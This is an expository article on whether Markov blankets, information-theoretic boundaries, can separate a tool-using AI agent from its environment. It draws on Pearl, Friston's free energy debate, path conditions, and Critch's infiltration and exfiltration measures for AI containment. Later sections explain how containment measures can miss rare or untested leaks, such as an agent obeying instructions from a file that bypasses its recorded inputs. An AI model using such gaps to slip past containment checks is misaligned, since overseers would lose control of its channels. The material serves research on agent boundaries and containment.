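# Can a Markov Blanket Separate a Tool-Using AI Agent from Its Environment?

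## What a Markov blanket is and what a tool-using AI agent consists of

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once their values are known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Someone who knows those values learns nothing more about the inside by examining the outside, or vice versa. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, where he used it to let a reasoning program ignore most of what it had stored. Other researchers have since used the concept to define the boundary between a thing and its surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston does so for self-maintaining things, including living ones, in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), though critics dispute that use.

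This definition is awkward to apply to AI agents. An AI agent, as the term is now commonly used, is a language model with software around it that lets it run programs, edit files, keep notes and use a network. It reads from its environment and writes to it, and some of what it writes later comes back as input. Whether any set of variables separates the agent from its environment depends partly on mathematics and partly on how engineers build the agent.

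### Conditional independence, in bits

Children with bigger feet read better, but among children of the same age shoe size is no guide to reading. Shoe size and reading skill are conditionally independent given age. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, give the exact condition. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for every value z that can occur,

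P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z).

Conditional mutual information measures how far two variables are from meeting this condition. It is the information, in bits, that X and Y carry about each other once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Here H(X|Z), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both Y and Z. The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, warn that data give only an estimate of this quantity. The estimate cannot be negative either, so it will usually be slightly positive even when the true value is zero.

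### Pearl's definition and the rule for graphs

Let V be a set of variables and let T, the target, be a subset of V. A set M of other variables in V is a Markov blanket of T if, given M, T is conditionally independent of all the remaining variables in V. A Markov boundary is a minimal blanket, meaning that removing any of its variables destroys the independence. Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* that some researchers use "blanket" only for the minimal set. They also prove that the boundary reduces uncertainty about the target as much as any set of variables can, and that adding more variables to it reduces the uncertainty no further.

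The set of all the other variables is always a Markov blanket for a target, because it leaves no variables outside that the target must be independent of. Every target therefore has a blanket, and the interesting cases are those where the blanket is small enough to leave some variables outside it.

If a directed graph without cycles describes the variables, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, one can read a blanket from the graph. Pearl and his co-authors show that any variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows lead to) and the children's other parents together form a blanket for it.

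The parents and children belong in the blanket because they carry influence in and out. The children's other parents belong there because knowing a common effect makes its causes dependent. Suppose that an agent and a human colleague each change a program. Each change has an independent 50% chance of being correct, and the tests pass only if both are correct. Before anyone runs the tests, the two changes carry no information about each other. If the tests fail, the chance that the agent's change is wrong rises to two thirds, and learning that the colleague's change was correct would make that certain. Averaged over passes and failures, the two changes share about 0.19 bits of information given the test result. The test result is a child of the agent's change, so a blanket that includes it must also include the colleague's change. Knowing a later consequence of the test result, such as an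 email about the failure, can also make the two changes dependent.

The inside of an agent consists of many variables. Liu and Liu show that one can usually build a blanket for a set of variables by combining the blankets of its members and removing the members themselves. Cohen and Parmentier (2019), in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, point out that a set then has both an "outer boundary", which is its own blanket and contains the nearest variables outside it, and an "inner boundary", which is the blanket of everything else and contains the set's own outermost variables. A target can also have more than one boundary. If two variables carry the same information about the target, as a file and its exact backup do, either can replace the other, and Liu and Liu prove that every case of multiple boundaries involves this kind of equivalence. Software contains many exact copies, so multiple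 boundaries are less unusual than they may seem.

A graph that includes every connection can show that a set of variables is a Markov blanket. If the set blocks every path between inside and outside, the two are independent given that set, whatever the probabilities are. An open path does not prove dependence, because a connection may carry no information in practice. For example, an agent may have permission to read a file that it never opens. Showing that an open path matters therefore requires measurement.

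### Three coins

Let E be a fair coin that represents some fact in the outside world. Let S be a reading of E that matches it with probability 0.9, and let I be an internal record that matches S with probability 0.9. The arrows run from E to S to I.

I matches E in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1, for the cases where two errors cancel out), and the two share about 0.32 bits of information. Once S is known, the uncertainty about I is 0.469 bits, and also knowing E does not reduce it. S is therefore a Markov blanket between I and E.

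With a shortcut added, I copies E directly in 20% of cases and copies S as before in the other 80%. I then matches S 92% of the time when S and E agree (0.2 plus 0.8 × 0.9), but only 72% when they disagree (0.8 × 0.9). The uncertainty about I is still 0.469 bits given S alone, but it drops to 0.448 bits given both S and E. S is therefore no longer a blanket, because I and E still share about 0.02 bits of information once S is known.

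The leak is small and easy to miss. In both versions, I agrees with S in exactly 90% of cases, so a log of only S and I would look the same with or without the shortcut. Only someone who also records E can detect the difference.

A bypass can also be repaired by adding what it carries to the set. Let D record what the direct line carries, which is the value of E when the line is open and an empty entry when it is shut. Then S and D together form a blanket. Anyone who can identify every channel can restore the independence this way, but the set grows with each addition.

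The blanket broke because some influence bypassed S. Two-way influence alone would not have broken it. If we remove the shortcut, let I drive an action A, and let A change the later state of the outside, E′, then the outside affects the inside through S and the inside affects the outside through A. Given S and A, the record I still shares zero bits with E and E′ together. This holds for one round trip. Many rounds are harder to handle because both sides also carry traces of earlier rounds.

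### Sensory and active states

The literature on living things divides the blanket along these lines. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) splits a whole system into four groups of variables. Internal states are those one counts as inside, and external states are those one counts as the environment. The other two groups lie between them. Sensory states are directly affected by external states but not by internal ones, and active states are directly affected by internal states but not by external ones. In the example, S is sensory and A is active. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (Da Costa, 2023) makes the word "directly" explicit. It is needed because an agent that asks for a file does influence what it reads next, but indirectly, through its action and the world's response.

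*Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) connects this split to Pearl's rule. It treats the internal variable's parents as sensory states, and its children and the children's other parents as active states. The other parents fit this description only loosely. In the example of the failed tests, the colleague's change belongs in the blanket, but nothing inside the agent affected it, so it is hard to see how it counts as an active state of the agent.

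### The parts of an agent

Most current agents share one design. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes it based on the code of Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, and reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Goose run the same core loop.

The core of a tool-using AI agent is a large language model, which one can treat as a function from one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to another. Training sets the model's weights, which stay fixed during use. Its activations are the intermediate values of a computation, and the system may cache some of them for a while to avoid recomputing them. The model retains nothing from one run to the next, and it draws its output tokens at random, so the same input can give different outputs. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that a researcher can therefore rerun an agent in a fresh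 copy of the same workspace, and if the model and surrounding software are unchanged, only the random draws will differ. Most systems studied in the Markov blanket literature, such as living cells, cannot be reset this way.

The context window is the text, split into tokens, that the model receives when it computes its next output. It typically holds standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. It has a hard length limit, which is one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

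The harness is the software around the model that assembles this text, runs the tool calls and stores the records. At the start of a turn, the harness adds the user's message to a working record and sends the record to the model. If the output contains a tool call, which is a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until an output contains no tool call, so one user message can set off dozens of rounds. The harness therefore strongly influences what the agent does. *Phronix* (2026), which concerns how agents acquire skills, describes the harness as selecting the skills and memories that enter the context window at each step, and the agent has to reconstruct from scratch whatever the harness leaves out.

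When the record outgrows the context window, the harness replaces it with a summary or a selection, which later calls use instead. The full transcript often stays in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Going back to the transcript each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history with Claude Fable 5 costs about $13 and takes some 26 minutes for a single query. They call the working record the agent's "internal state", but this is an engineering term. Whether the record is internal in the sense of a Markov blanket remains open, since the harness keeps it outside the model.

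Tools are programs that the harness runs at the model's request to read and edit files, execute commands or search the web. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of harnesses for software engineering, notes that the design of these tools determines both what the model can observe in a codebase and what it can do there.

A persistent store consists of files, databases or notes that outlast a session and that the harness loads into later ones. In the architecture that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes for Claude Code, Codex and the agent OpenClaw, the harness builds the system prompt at the start of a session from several components, including a memory that carries over between sessions. Much of this material is stored in plain text files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so a line in a file on disk can become part of the model's standing instructions the next time the agent starts. *A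 Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides agent memory into internal memory, which includes weights, activations and caches, and external memory, which includes text records and searchable databases.

Some agents also start sub-agents. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on an agent system for designing rockets, describes a sub-agent as having its own context window, system prompt and selection of tools. Only a summary of its final response goes into the conversation of the agent that started it. But two sub-agents of the same parent may work on the same files, so they are connected through those files as well as through the summaries.

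### Read-write coupling

Read-write coupling means that an agent can both read and change the same part of the world, which others may also change. A common example is a coding agent working in a shared repository, where a program's files are stored. The agent opens a file, rewrites a function, runs the tests and receives the output. Meanwhile, a colleague changes the same file. When the agent opens it again, the file contains both its own edits and the colleague's.

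By the definitions above, that file is not a sensory state, because the agent changes it, and not an active state, because the colleague changes it. The natural remedy is to count the file as external and place the blanket at the individual reads and writes. The text a read returns is then sensory, and the text a write sends is active. The blanket then holds however tight the coupling is, for the same reason that A and E′ did not break it in the example.

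The case is different if an external change reaches an internal state without passing through a sensory state. Suppose we count the agent's notes as internal because they are its memory, but the notes file sits in the shared repository. A colleague who edits the file changes an internal state, and no tool result carries the change. This is the same direct copy from E to I as before. We can fix this by counting the notes as external and their loading into the context window as a sensory state. But then the agent's memory is part of its environment, which is a strange result if the aim was to find the agent's boundary.

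### Two questions

There are two questions here, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether some of the variables, but not all, separate the chosen inside from the outside, so that once their values are known, neither side carries any information about the other. This is a question of fact once someone has fixed the variables and the partition. The second is whether what the separating set encloses should be called the agent.

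People who build agents draw the line between agent and environment in different places. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, puts the boundary at the point where the model generates its output, so context management, memory and tools all belong to the environment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines the agent as the model plus a harness, and lists a store for state and artifacts among the harness's six components. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes an explicit memory and a set of tools in the agent, and gives the environment a separate set of hidden states.

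None of these boundaries was chosen by testing for independence. The MiniMax developers chose theirs because it simplifies training. Each pair of a context and an output becomes one training example, and the training method works the same way whether the harness extended the context, shortened it or completely rewrote it. That is a good reason to train a model this way, but it is not evidence about conditional mutual information. A boundary at the model's output might well pass the first test, but it would enclose only a fixed set of weights and the current activations. Most people mean a good deal more than that when they talk about an agent that worked on their code all week.

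## Mathematics of separation between two systems that keep influencing each other

Any boundary that encloses more than one run of the model has to hold while the agent and its environment repeatedly act on each other. The coin example above covered only one round trip. Most of the mathematics for many round trips comes from the literature on living systems, where a dispute over Karl Friston's work clarified what such a boundary guarantees.

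### Friston's proposal

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, considered a system whose variables change continuously under fixed rules, with some random noise added. He sorted the variables into internal states x, external states y, sensory states s and active states a, and restricted what each group can respond to:

- The external states y and the sensory states s change in response to y, s and a.
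- The internal states x and the active states a change in response to x, s and a.

The rules for the outside y and the sensory states s don't include the inside x, and the rules for x and the active states a don't include y. So x and y can influence each other only through s and a, which together form the candidate blanket b.

Friston also assumed that the system is ergodic, which means that the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value in the long run. These shares make up the stationary distribution, which gives the probability of finding the system in each state at a random moment.

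Friston argued that a blanket is "(almost) inevitable" wherever forces act only over short distances. Distant parts of a system then cannot affect each other directly, and whatever lies between them separates them. He called this argument a "heuristic proof". His example is a cell, whose membrane lies between its contents and its surroundings. A candle flame, in his view, has no blanket, because the gas streaming off it destroys any arrangement of molecules almost immediately. The premise that forces act only over short distances does not carry over well to software, since two programs on different continents may be only one network request apart.

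The proposal involves two conditions, which Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, keep separate. One is that the rules contain no direct influence between inside and outside, as in the list above. The other is the snapshot condition, which requires the inside and the outside to be independent at one moment, given the blanket at that same moment:

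p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) · p(y | b).

The absence of direct influence concerns how the system changes, while the snapshot condition concerns the states it is found in. Aguilera and colleagues compare this difference to the one between the physical connections among brain regions and the correlations in their activity.

In his 2013 paper, Friston presented the rules as a formal expression of the blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai report in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) that he went further in his 2019 monograph, claiming that the rules imply the snapshot condition. A system of coins is a counterexample to that claim.

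### A coin that both sides copy

At each step t, let the blanket b be a fresh toss of a fair coin. At the next step, the inside and the outside each copy it:

xₜ₊₁ = bₜ and yₜ₊₁ = bₜ.

Neither side ever affects the other, so there is no direct influence. At any given step, x and y both hold the previous toss, bₜ₋₁, and therefore always agree. The current toss bₜ is new and carries no information about the previous one. Someone who knows only bₜ has one full bit of uncertainty about xₜ, and looking at yₜ removes all of it:

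I(xₜ; yₜ | bₜ) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

This is the largest failure of the snapshot condition that is possible for two coins. But someone who also knows the previous toss already knows xₜ, so yₜ adds nothing:

I(xₜ; yₜ | bₜ, bₜ₋₁) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

Pearl's rule for graphs gives the same answer if the graph has a separate variable for each moment. Arrows run from bₜ₋₁ to both xₜ and yₜ, so the common cause of the two sides is the blanket's old value, while the snapshot condition uses only its new value, bₜ.

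The size of the leak depends on how fast the blanket changes. Suppose b keeps its value in 90% of steps and flips in the other 10%. Its current value then usually matches the previous one, so x and y share only 0.47 bits given bₜ. If b keeps its value in 99% of steps, they share 0.08 bits. A blanket that changes slowly compared with the two sides therefore nearly meets the snapshot condition.

Memory makes the problem worse. If x and y both store the first toss and never overwrite it, they share one bit forever. Conditioning on the blanket's last thousand states does not remove this dependence unless those states include b₀.

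The snapshot condition can also hold when there is direct influence. Let the inside state x be a fresh coin toss at every step, and let the outside state y copy the previous x with nothing in between. At any moment, x holds the new toss and y holds the old one, so they share no information. Yet x completely determines the next y. The influence takes one step to arrive, so it does not show up in a snapshot.

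### The counterexamples and the reply

Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other within the class of systems Friston considered. They used four variables, one of each kind. Each variable tends to return to zero, responds linearly to some of the others and receives independent noise. In one example, every influence that Friston's rules allow has a strength of −2/3, and the inside and outside don't influence each other directly. The stationary distribution they give still yields a correlation of about 0.15 between x and y given s and a, or about 0.017 bits of mutual information.

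The leak is small but typical. The four-variable system has two adjustable strengths, and with the first held fixed, the leak disappears at only a few isolated values of the second. Biehl and colleagues also constructed the opposite case, in which the inside and the outside influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, yet the snapshot condition holds exactly. They found this strength by solving a fifth-degree equation, so the independence is a numerical coincidence and does not come from any boundary.

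Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They conceded the main point, that in general neither condition implies the other, and acknowledged at least one technical error in the 2019 monograph. They argued that the free energy principle remains intact because it applies only to systems that meet both conditions, a restriction that early versions had not made explicit.

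This 2021 reply makes the blanket a requirement that a system must meet before the theory applies to it, whereas in 2013 it was something that short-range forces would almost always produce. Anyone applying the theory to an AI agent therefore has to show that the agent has a blanket, and cannot infer this from the fact that the agent interacts with the world only through inputs and outputs.

### Solenoidal flow

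Friston and his co-authors then looked for rules that would guarantee both conditions. These rules depend on what physicists call solenoidal flow. If a marble is rolling in a bowl on a shaking table, part of its motion takes it downhill, towards the places where it spends most of its time. Another part may carry it around the bowl at a constant height, and this circulation is the solenoidal flow. It does not change the stationary distribution, which is how often the marble visits each place, but it does change how the variables influence one another.

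For linear systems, the relation is

J = (Q − Γ) H.

J is a table of the direct influences between variables. H is a table of their statistical dependencies, in which a zero means that two variables are independent given all the others. Γ contains the strength of the noise on each variable, and Q describes the circulation. If there is no circulation, each entry of J is the matching entry of H multiplied by a noise strength. The two tables then have zeros in the same places, so the absence of direct influence produces a blanket. With circulation, an entry of J can combine several entries of H, so the zeros no longer have to match.

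Circulation is hard to avoid in a system that senses and acts. When the noise is equally strong everywhere, a linear system has no circulation only if every influence comes with an equal influence in the other direction. A sensory state that affects the inside without being affected by it violates this condition.

Friston and colleagues therefore allow circulation within each half of the system but not between the halves. One half consists of the internal and active states, and the other consists of the external and sensory states. They also require active states to be independent of external states, and sensory states to be independent of internal states, given the remaining variables. Together these restrictions guarantee a blanket.

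Some earlier work used a stricter version, in which no circulation links the inside or the outside to any other group. Biehl and colleagues show that sensory states can then no longer influence the inside directly, and active states can no longer influence the outside directly. The four groups form a chain from y to s to a to x, which makes the names "sensory" and "active" questionable. Friston and his co-authors reply that this chain is a special case, though perhaps a common one where interactions are short-range. In a simple cell, for instance, the sensory surface shields the active states beneath it from the outside.

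### How often the snapshot condition holds

Aguilera and colleagues examined the simplest systems that can contain a loop of perception and action, which are linear systems with weak influences. Write c(s→x) for the strength with which s influences x. If there is no direct influence between inside and outside and the noise is equally strong everywhere, the entry of H that connects x and y is proportional to

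−¼ [c(s→x) · c(s→y) + c(a→x) · c(a→y)],

plus smaller terms. The snapshot condition holds only if this entry is zero.

Each product in the formula multiplies a blanket variable's influence on one side by its influence on the other. The leak therefore arises as it did in the coin example, because a blanket variable drives both sides and both retain a trace of its earlier values. The expression is zero if the two products cancel, or if each blanket variable drives only one side, as in a loop where y drives s, s drives x, x drives a, and a drives y. Even in that loop, stronger influences generally bring the leak back through the smaller terms.

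The restrictions on circulation are even harder to meet. To remove circulation between the groups, Aguilera and colleagues had to make all influences between them symmetric, which rules out the usual asymmetry between an agent and its environment. They conclude that the requirements hold only for "a very narrow space of parameters". They give no percentage, but the space is narrow because the snapshot condition requires an exact equation between the strengths, which strengths chosen at random will almost never satisfy.

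This result concerns exact blankets, but approximate ones are much more common. If all four strengths in the formula are 0.1, the remaining correlation is about 0.005, and x and y share only about 0.00002 bits of information, so a weakly coupled system nearly has a blanket. The shared information grows with the fourth power of the strengths, so doubling them multiplies it by sixteen. Weak coupling is therefore a poor assumption for AI agents, which often respond strongly to what they read, as when one error message leads a coding agent to rewrite a whole function.

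*Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (Boege, Drton and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result, which also covers non-linear systems, about which independences follow from the pattern of influences alone, whatever their strengths. Two variables are linked, in the sense used here, if one influences the other or a third variable influences both, directly or through other variables. The theorem implies that no set of other variables is guaranteed to separate two linked variables. In a feedback loop, every variable eventually influences every other, so all pairs are linked and the pattern does not guarantee any snapshot blanket.

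The same problem arises without two-way influence, in a one-way chain from E to S to I, because E influences all three variables. S was a blanket in the earlier example, where each variable took a value only once. When all three keep changing and the system has settled into its stationary distribution, the pattern of influences no longer guarantees that S is a blanket.

In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) responded to Aguilera and colleagues by deriving exactly when the absence of direct influence between internal and external variables is sufficient for a Markov blanket. In the linear case, a sum has to be zero for each pair of an internal and an external variable. Each term in the sum is the circulation between the external variable and a third variable, multiplied by the statistical dependence between that third variable and the internal one. If there is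 no circulation between different variables, every term is zero and the blanket is guaranteed.

Heins and Da Costa also argue that these sums will probably be zero in large systems where most variables interact with only a few others. If two lists of 100 numbers each have 10 non-zero entries in random positions, the chance that no position is non-zero in both is about 33%. For lists of 10,000 numbers, still with 10 non-zero entries each, it is about 99%.

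However, an exact blanket requires every sum to be zero. With a thousand variables on each side there are a million sums, and if 1% of them are nonzero, about ten thousand pairs remain dependent. The argument is more convincing if interactions are local in space, because most pairs are then far apart and only a few neighbours have nonzero sums. Heins and Da Costa treat locality as an assumption that future work should check.

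By this point the two sides agreed on most of the mathematics. Heins and Da Costa write that they generally agree with Aguilera and colleagues that direct influence and conditional independence have no simple relationship. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) mainly discuss other parts of Aguilera and colleagues' paper. They also accept its results as accurate but deny that these results undermine the free energy principle. Researchers have since turned to numerical tests in simulated systems, as in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026).

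### Using the whole history

In the coin example, knowing the previous toss restored the independence. The path condition extends this idea to the full record. It requires the whole history of the inside to be independent of the whole history of the outside, given the whole history of the blanket:

p(x₀…xₙ, y₀…yₙ | b₀…bₙ) = p(x₀…xₙ | b₀…bₙ) · p(y₀…yₙ | b₀…bₙ).

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) derives this condition in continuous time from the 2013 rules and independent noise. Later papers, such as *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), also define the blanket in terms of paths. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) stresses that a system can have a path-based blanket without having one in its stationary distribution.

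The path condition does not require a stationary distribution, so it is a better fit for AI agents, since a coding agent that completes a task and stops never settles into long-run behaviour.

In discrete time, the proof takes only a few lines. Assume the following:

- yₜ₊₁ and sₜ₊₁ depend only on yₜ, bₜ and noise.
- xₜ₊₁ and aₜ₊₁ depend only on xₜ, bₜ and noise.
- The starting states x₀, a₀, y₀ and s₀ and all the noise terms are independent of one another.

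The probability of a complete history is then the product of the starting probabilities and one factor for each update. Group the factors by side:

G = p(x₀) p(a₀) · ∏ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, bₜ) p(aₜ₊₁ | xₜ, bₜ)

K = p(y₀) p(s₀) · ∏ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, bₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | yₜ, bₜ)

p(complete history) = G · K

Here ∏ means the product over all steps from t = 0 to n − 1. Because G contains no y and K contains no x, once the history of the blanket is fixed, G depends only on the history of the inside and K only on the history of the outside. When a joint probability is a product of two such terms, the two histories are independent given the blanket's history, which is the path condition.

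The proof does not require linear rules or weak influences, and it works for any number of steps. Conditioning on the blanket's history up to now is therefore enough to make the present inside state independent of the present outside state.

The assumption about starting states is easy to violate. If someone starts recording the coin system in the middle of a run, x₀ and y₀ are both copies of an earlier toss, and the two histories share one bit that nothing in the record can explain. The same can happen if an agent resumes last week's project with last week's notes and the log covers only today. A shared source of randomness has a similar effect, because it adds a factor that involves both x and y.

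The main drawback of the path condition is the size of its blanket, which must include everything that has crossed the boundary since the start. The snapshot condition uses only the current values of s and a. Storing the full record and counting it as part of the blanket would satisfy the snapshot condition too, but the blanket would then grow with every step.

### A blanket variable that both sides set

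The proof works because each blanket variable responds to only one side. Suppose that the blanket also contains a variable m that responds to both, like a file that an agent and a colleague both edit. The factor for its update is

p(mₜ₊₁ | xₜ, yₜ, bₜ).

This factor contains both x and y, so it fits into neither G nor K, and the factors cannot be grouped by side.

For example, let x and y be independent fair coin tosses, made anew at every step, and let m record at the next step whether they matched. On its own, m carries no information about x. But anyone who knows both m and y can work out x, so given the history of m, the two sides share one bit for every recorded comparison. Neither side directly influences the other, and the snapshot condition holds because m depends only on the previous tosses and the current ones are new. Only the path condition reveals the dependence. If m instead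 records whether both coins came up heads, the two sides share less information per comparison, exactly as much as the two program changes shared given the test result.

Beck and Ramstead overlook this problem when they state that the path condition holds for equations in which the inside and the outside can both drive the same blanket variable. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) makes the same claim.

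Beck and Ramstead reason that once the blanket's history is known, one can treat it as a known force acting on two separate systems. This correctly describes how the blanket affects the two sides, but the blanket's history is also evidence of how the two sides affected it. Suppose the blanket state m changes at a rate of x + y plus noise, where x and y are the states of the two sides. If m rises quickly while y is low, x is probably high. So even when the history of m is known, learning about y changes what one should believe about x.

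Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also give a second set of equations, in which sensory and active states respond to different sides, and the proof does apply to those. It also applies to the equations in Friston and colleagues' paper on paths. They correctly explain that no rule in their system depends on both internal and external states, but their formula for this requirement is too weak. It requires only that a mixed derivative be zero, which is also true of x + y, even though x + y depends on both x and y.

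Recording the inside's contribution separately solves the problem. If x can change m only by first setting an active state a, and a is part of the recorded blanket, then m responds directly to a and the outside but not to x. This makes m an ordinary sensory state, so its factor belongs in K and the proof works again.

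## Formal boundaries for agents: measuring what crosses and how far ahead the boundary holds

The path condition either holds or fails, and few real agents will meet it exactly, so it would be more useful to know how badly a boundary fails and how far into the future it holds. Two formalisms developed with artificial agents in mind help with this. One measures how much information bypasses a boundary at each step, and the other calculates how large a boundary must be to determine an agent's state a given number of steps ahead.

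### Critch's approximate directed Markov blanket

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defined the boundary of a living system in a way that he hoped would help with problems such as containment, which means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through specified channels. He treats the world as a Markov chain, so the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state. That state includes every detail of the world, and he splits it into four parts:

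- V, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- A, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the viscera mainly control.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

These are roughly the internal, active, sensory and external states of the earlier sections. The split is looser than Friston's because "mainly" allows a boundary feature to respond a little to the other side.

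Let a prime mark the next step. Critch then defines two quantities:

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is the information that the present environment contains about the system's next internal and active states, beyond what V, A and P already provide. Exfiltration is the corresponding quantity in the outward direction. What the system perceives through P does not count as infiltration because P is among the known variables. Likewise, what the system does through A does not count as exfiltration.

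In the three-coin example from the first section, suppose the world tosses a new coin E at every step, P is the reading of that coin, and V′ is the record the system makes. Infiltration is zero without the shortcut and about 0.02 bits per step with it.

An older measure shows why it matters that P is among the known variables. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) looked for biological individuals by calculating I(S′; E | S), where S is the state of the whole system. If this is zero, the system is "informationally closed", an idea that *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) traces to Bertschinger and colleagues (2006). If S consists of V, A and P, the older measure equals infiltration plus any new information that arrives through P′. An agent that constantly reads web pages is therefore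 far from closed, but its infiltration can still be zero.

Krakauer and colleagues also point out that closure does not require causal independence. The environment may act on the system as long as the system's own state already predicts the effect. Infiltration can be zero in the same situation, so a value of zero does not rule out a direct connection.

Critch combines the values for all steps into one number, but leaves open whether to use an average, a discounted average or the maximum. If one bit leaks at step 500 of a 1,000-step run and nothing leaks at the others, the maximum is 1 bit and the average is 0.001 bits. A discounted average that gives each step 1% less weight than the one before is about 0.00007 bits. The maximum seems the better choice for safety, because one bit is enough to convey whether an agent should delete a database.

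Even the maximum can hide a rare leak, because mutual information is itself an average over all possible outcomes. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of leaking one bit, infiltration is at most about 0.001 bits at every step.

### Why exact prediction requires zero infiltration

Critch describes the system's behaviour with a decision rule that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. Because the rule does not take E as an input, it can predict the system exactly only if the true probabilities don't depend on E once V, A and P are known. This conditional independence holds only when infiltration is zero, so if infiltration is positive, every such rule is at least slightly wrong.

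We can also calculate how wrong it is. One error measure that Critch suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. This error is the sum of two parts:

error of the rule = infiltration + error compared with the best rule that ignores E

The second part is zero for the best rule, so infiltration is the smallest error any such rule can have. In the example with the shortcut, that smallest error is about 0.02 bits per step.

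A small error means that the rule predicts the system well. It does not mean that the system makes good decisions.

Critch's full definition of a living system also requires the boundary and the viscera together to implement a decision-making process that keeps the boundary in existence. He avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic. Conversely, many AI agents don't meet this condition. For example, a coding agent that finishes its task and shuts down does nothing to preserve its boundary. One can still calculate its infiltration and exfiltration, because neither depends on this condition.

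### What the two measures detect and miss

Infiltration and exfiltration are both zero when the inside and the outside copy the same coin, although the snapshot condition fails by a full bit. If the coin is P, then P alone determines V′ and E′, and neither side adds anything. The snapshot condition concerns what the two sides have in common now, while infiltration and exfiltration concern what crosses between them without passing through the boundary. For an AI agent, what crosses is usually more relevant than what is shared. An agent that read a file yesterday may still have the file's contents in its record today, and this would not normally be considered a leak.

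The measures also detect influence that a snapshot misses. In the earlier example where the outside copies the previous inside coin directly, the snapshot condition holds but exfiltration is one bit per step. They also detect when both sides set a boundary variable. If m records whether the inside and outside coins matched, counting m as active gives one bit of infiltration, and counting it as passive gives one bit of exfiltration.

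However, zero infiltration and zero exfiltration do not guarantee the path condition. Suppose that V and E both receive the same new coin toss at every step, and the boundary does not record it. Neither the present V nor the present E carries information about the next toss, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. Yet V and E always agree, and even the boundary's whole history does not explain their agreement.

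*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) rules this case out. It uses the same kind of one-step independence, but also requires the joint probability of the next inside and outside states to be a product of two factors, one for each side. If the starting states are also independent, the path condition follows by the proof in the previous section.

Steps that are too long cause a similar problem. If an unpredictable message appears in the environment and reaches the inside within the same step, infiltration does not include it, because the message was not part of E when the step began.

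Both measures also depend on the probabilities of different histories. If E never varies, it carries no information, so infiltration is zero however large the gap in the boundary is. For example, an agent might follow any instruction in a certain file that bypasses P. If nobody edits the file during a test, infiltration is zero, but that is little evidence of what will happen once someone does edit it.

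### Boundaried Markov processes

Infiltration covers only one step ahead. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines a boundary for any number of steps. The world in the paper is a computation spread over many locations, each holding one symbol. An agent is part of this world and occupies a finite number of its locations.

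Let F be a finite set of locations, ω the state of the whole world, and T the rule that updates it. F has a k-horizon boundaried Markov process if there is a finite set of boundary locations, b, and a function g such that

g(ω_F, ω_b) = [Tᵏ(ω)]_F for every world state ω.

The subscripts denote the part of the state at those locations, and Tᵏ means k updates in a row. So the present contents of F and b determine what F will contain k steps from now, whatever the rest of the world contains.

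This is stricter than zero infiltration because it must hold for every possible state, however improbable. An agent that follows instructions in a file would fail this test if the file lay outside b, even if nobody ever edited it. The definition is also narrower because the paper considers only deterministic updates, although it notes that random ones are possible.

Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A cell and its eight neighbours therefore determine the cell's state one step ahead.

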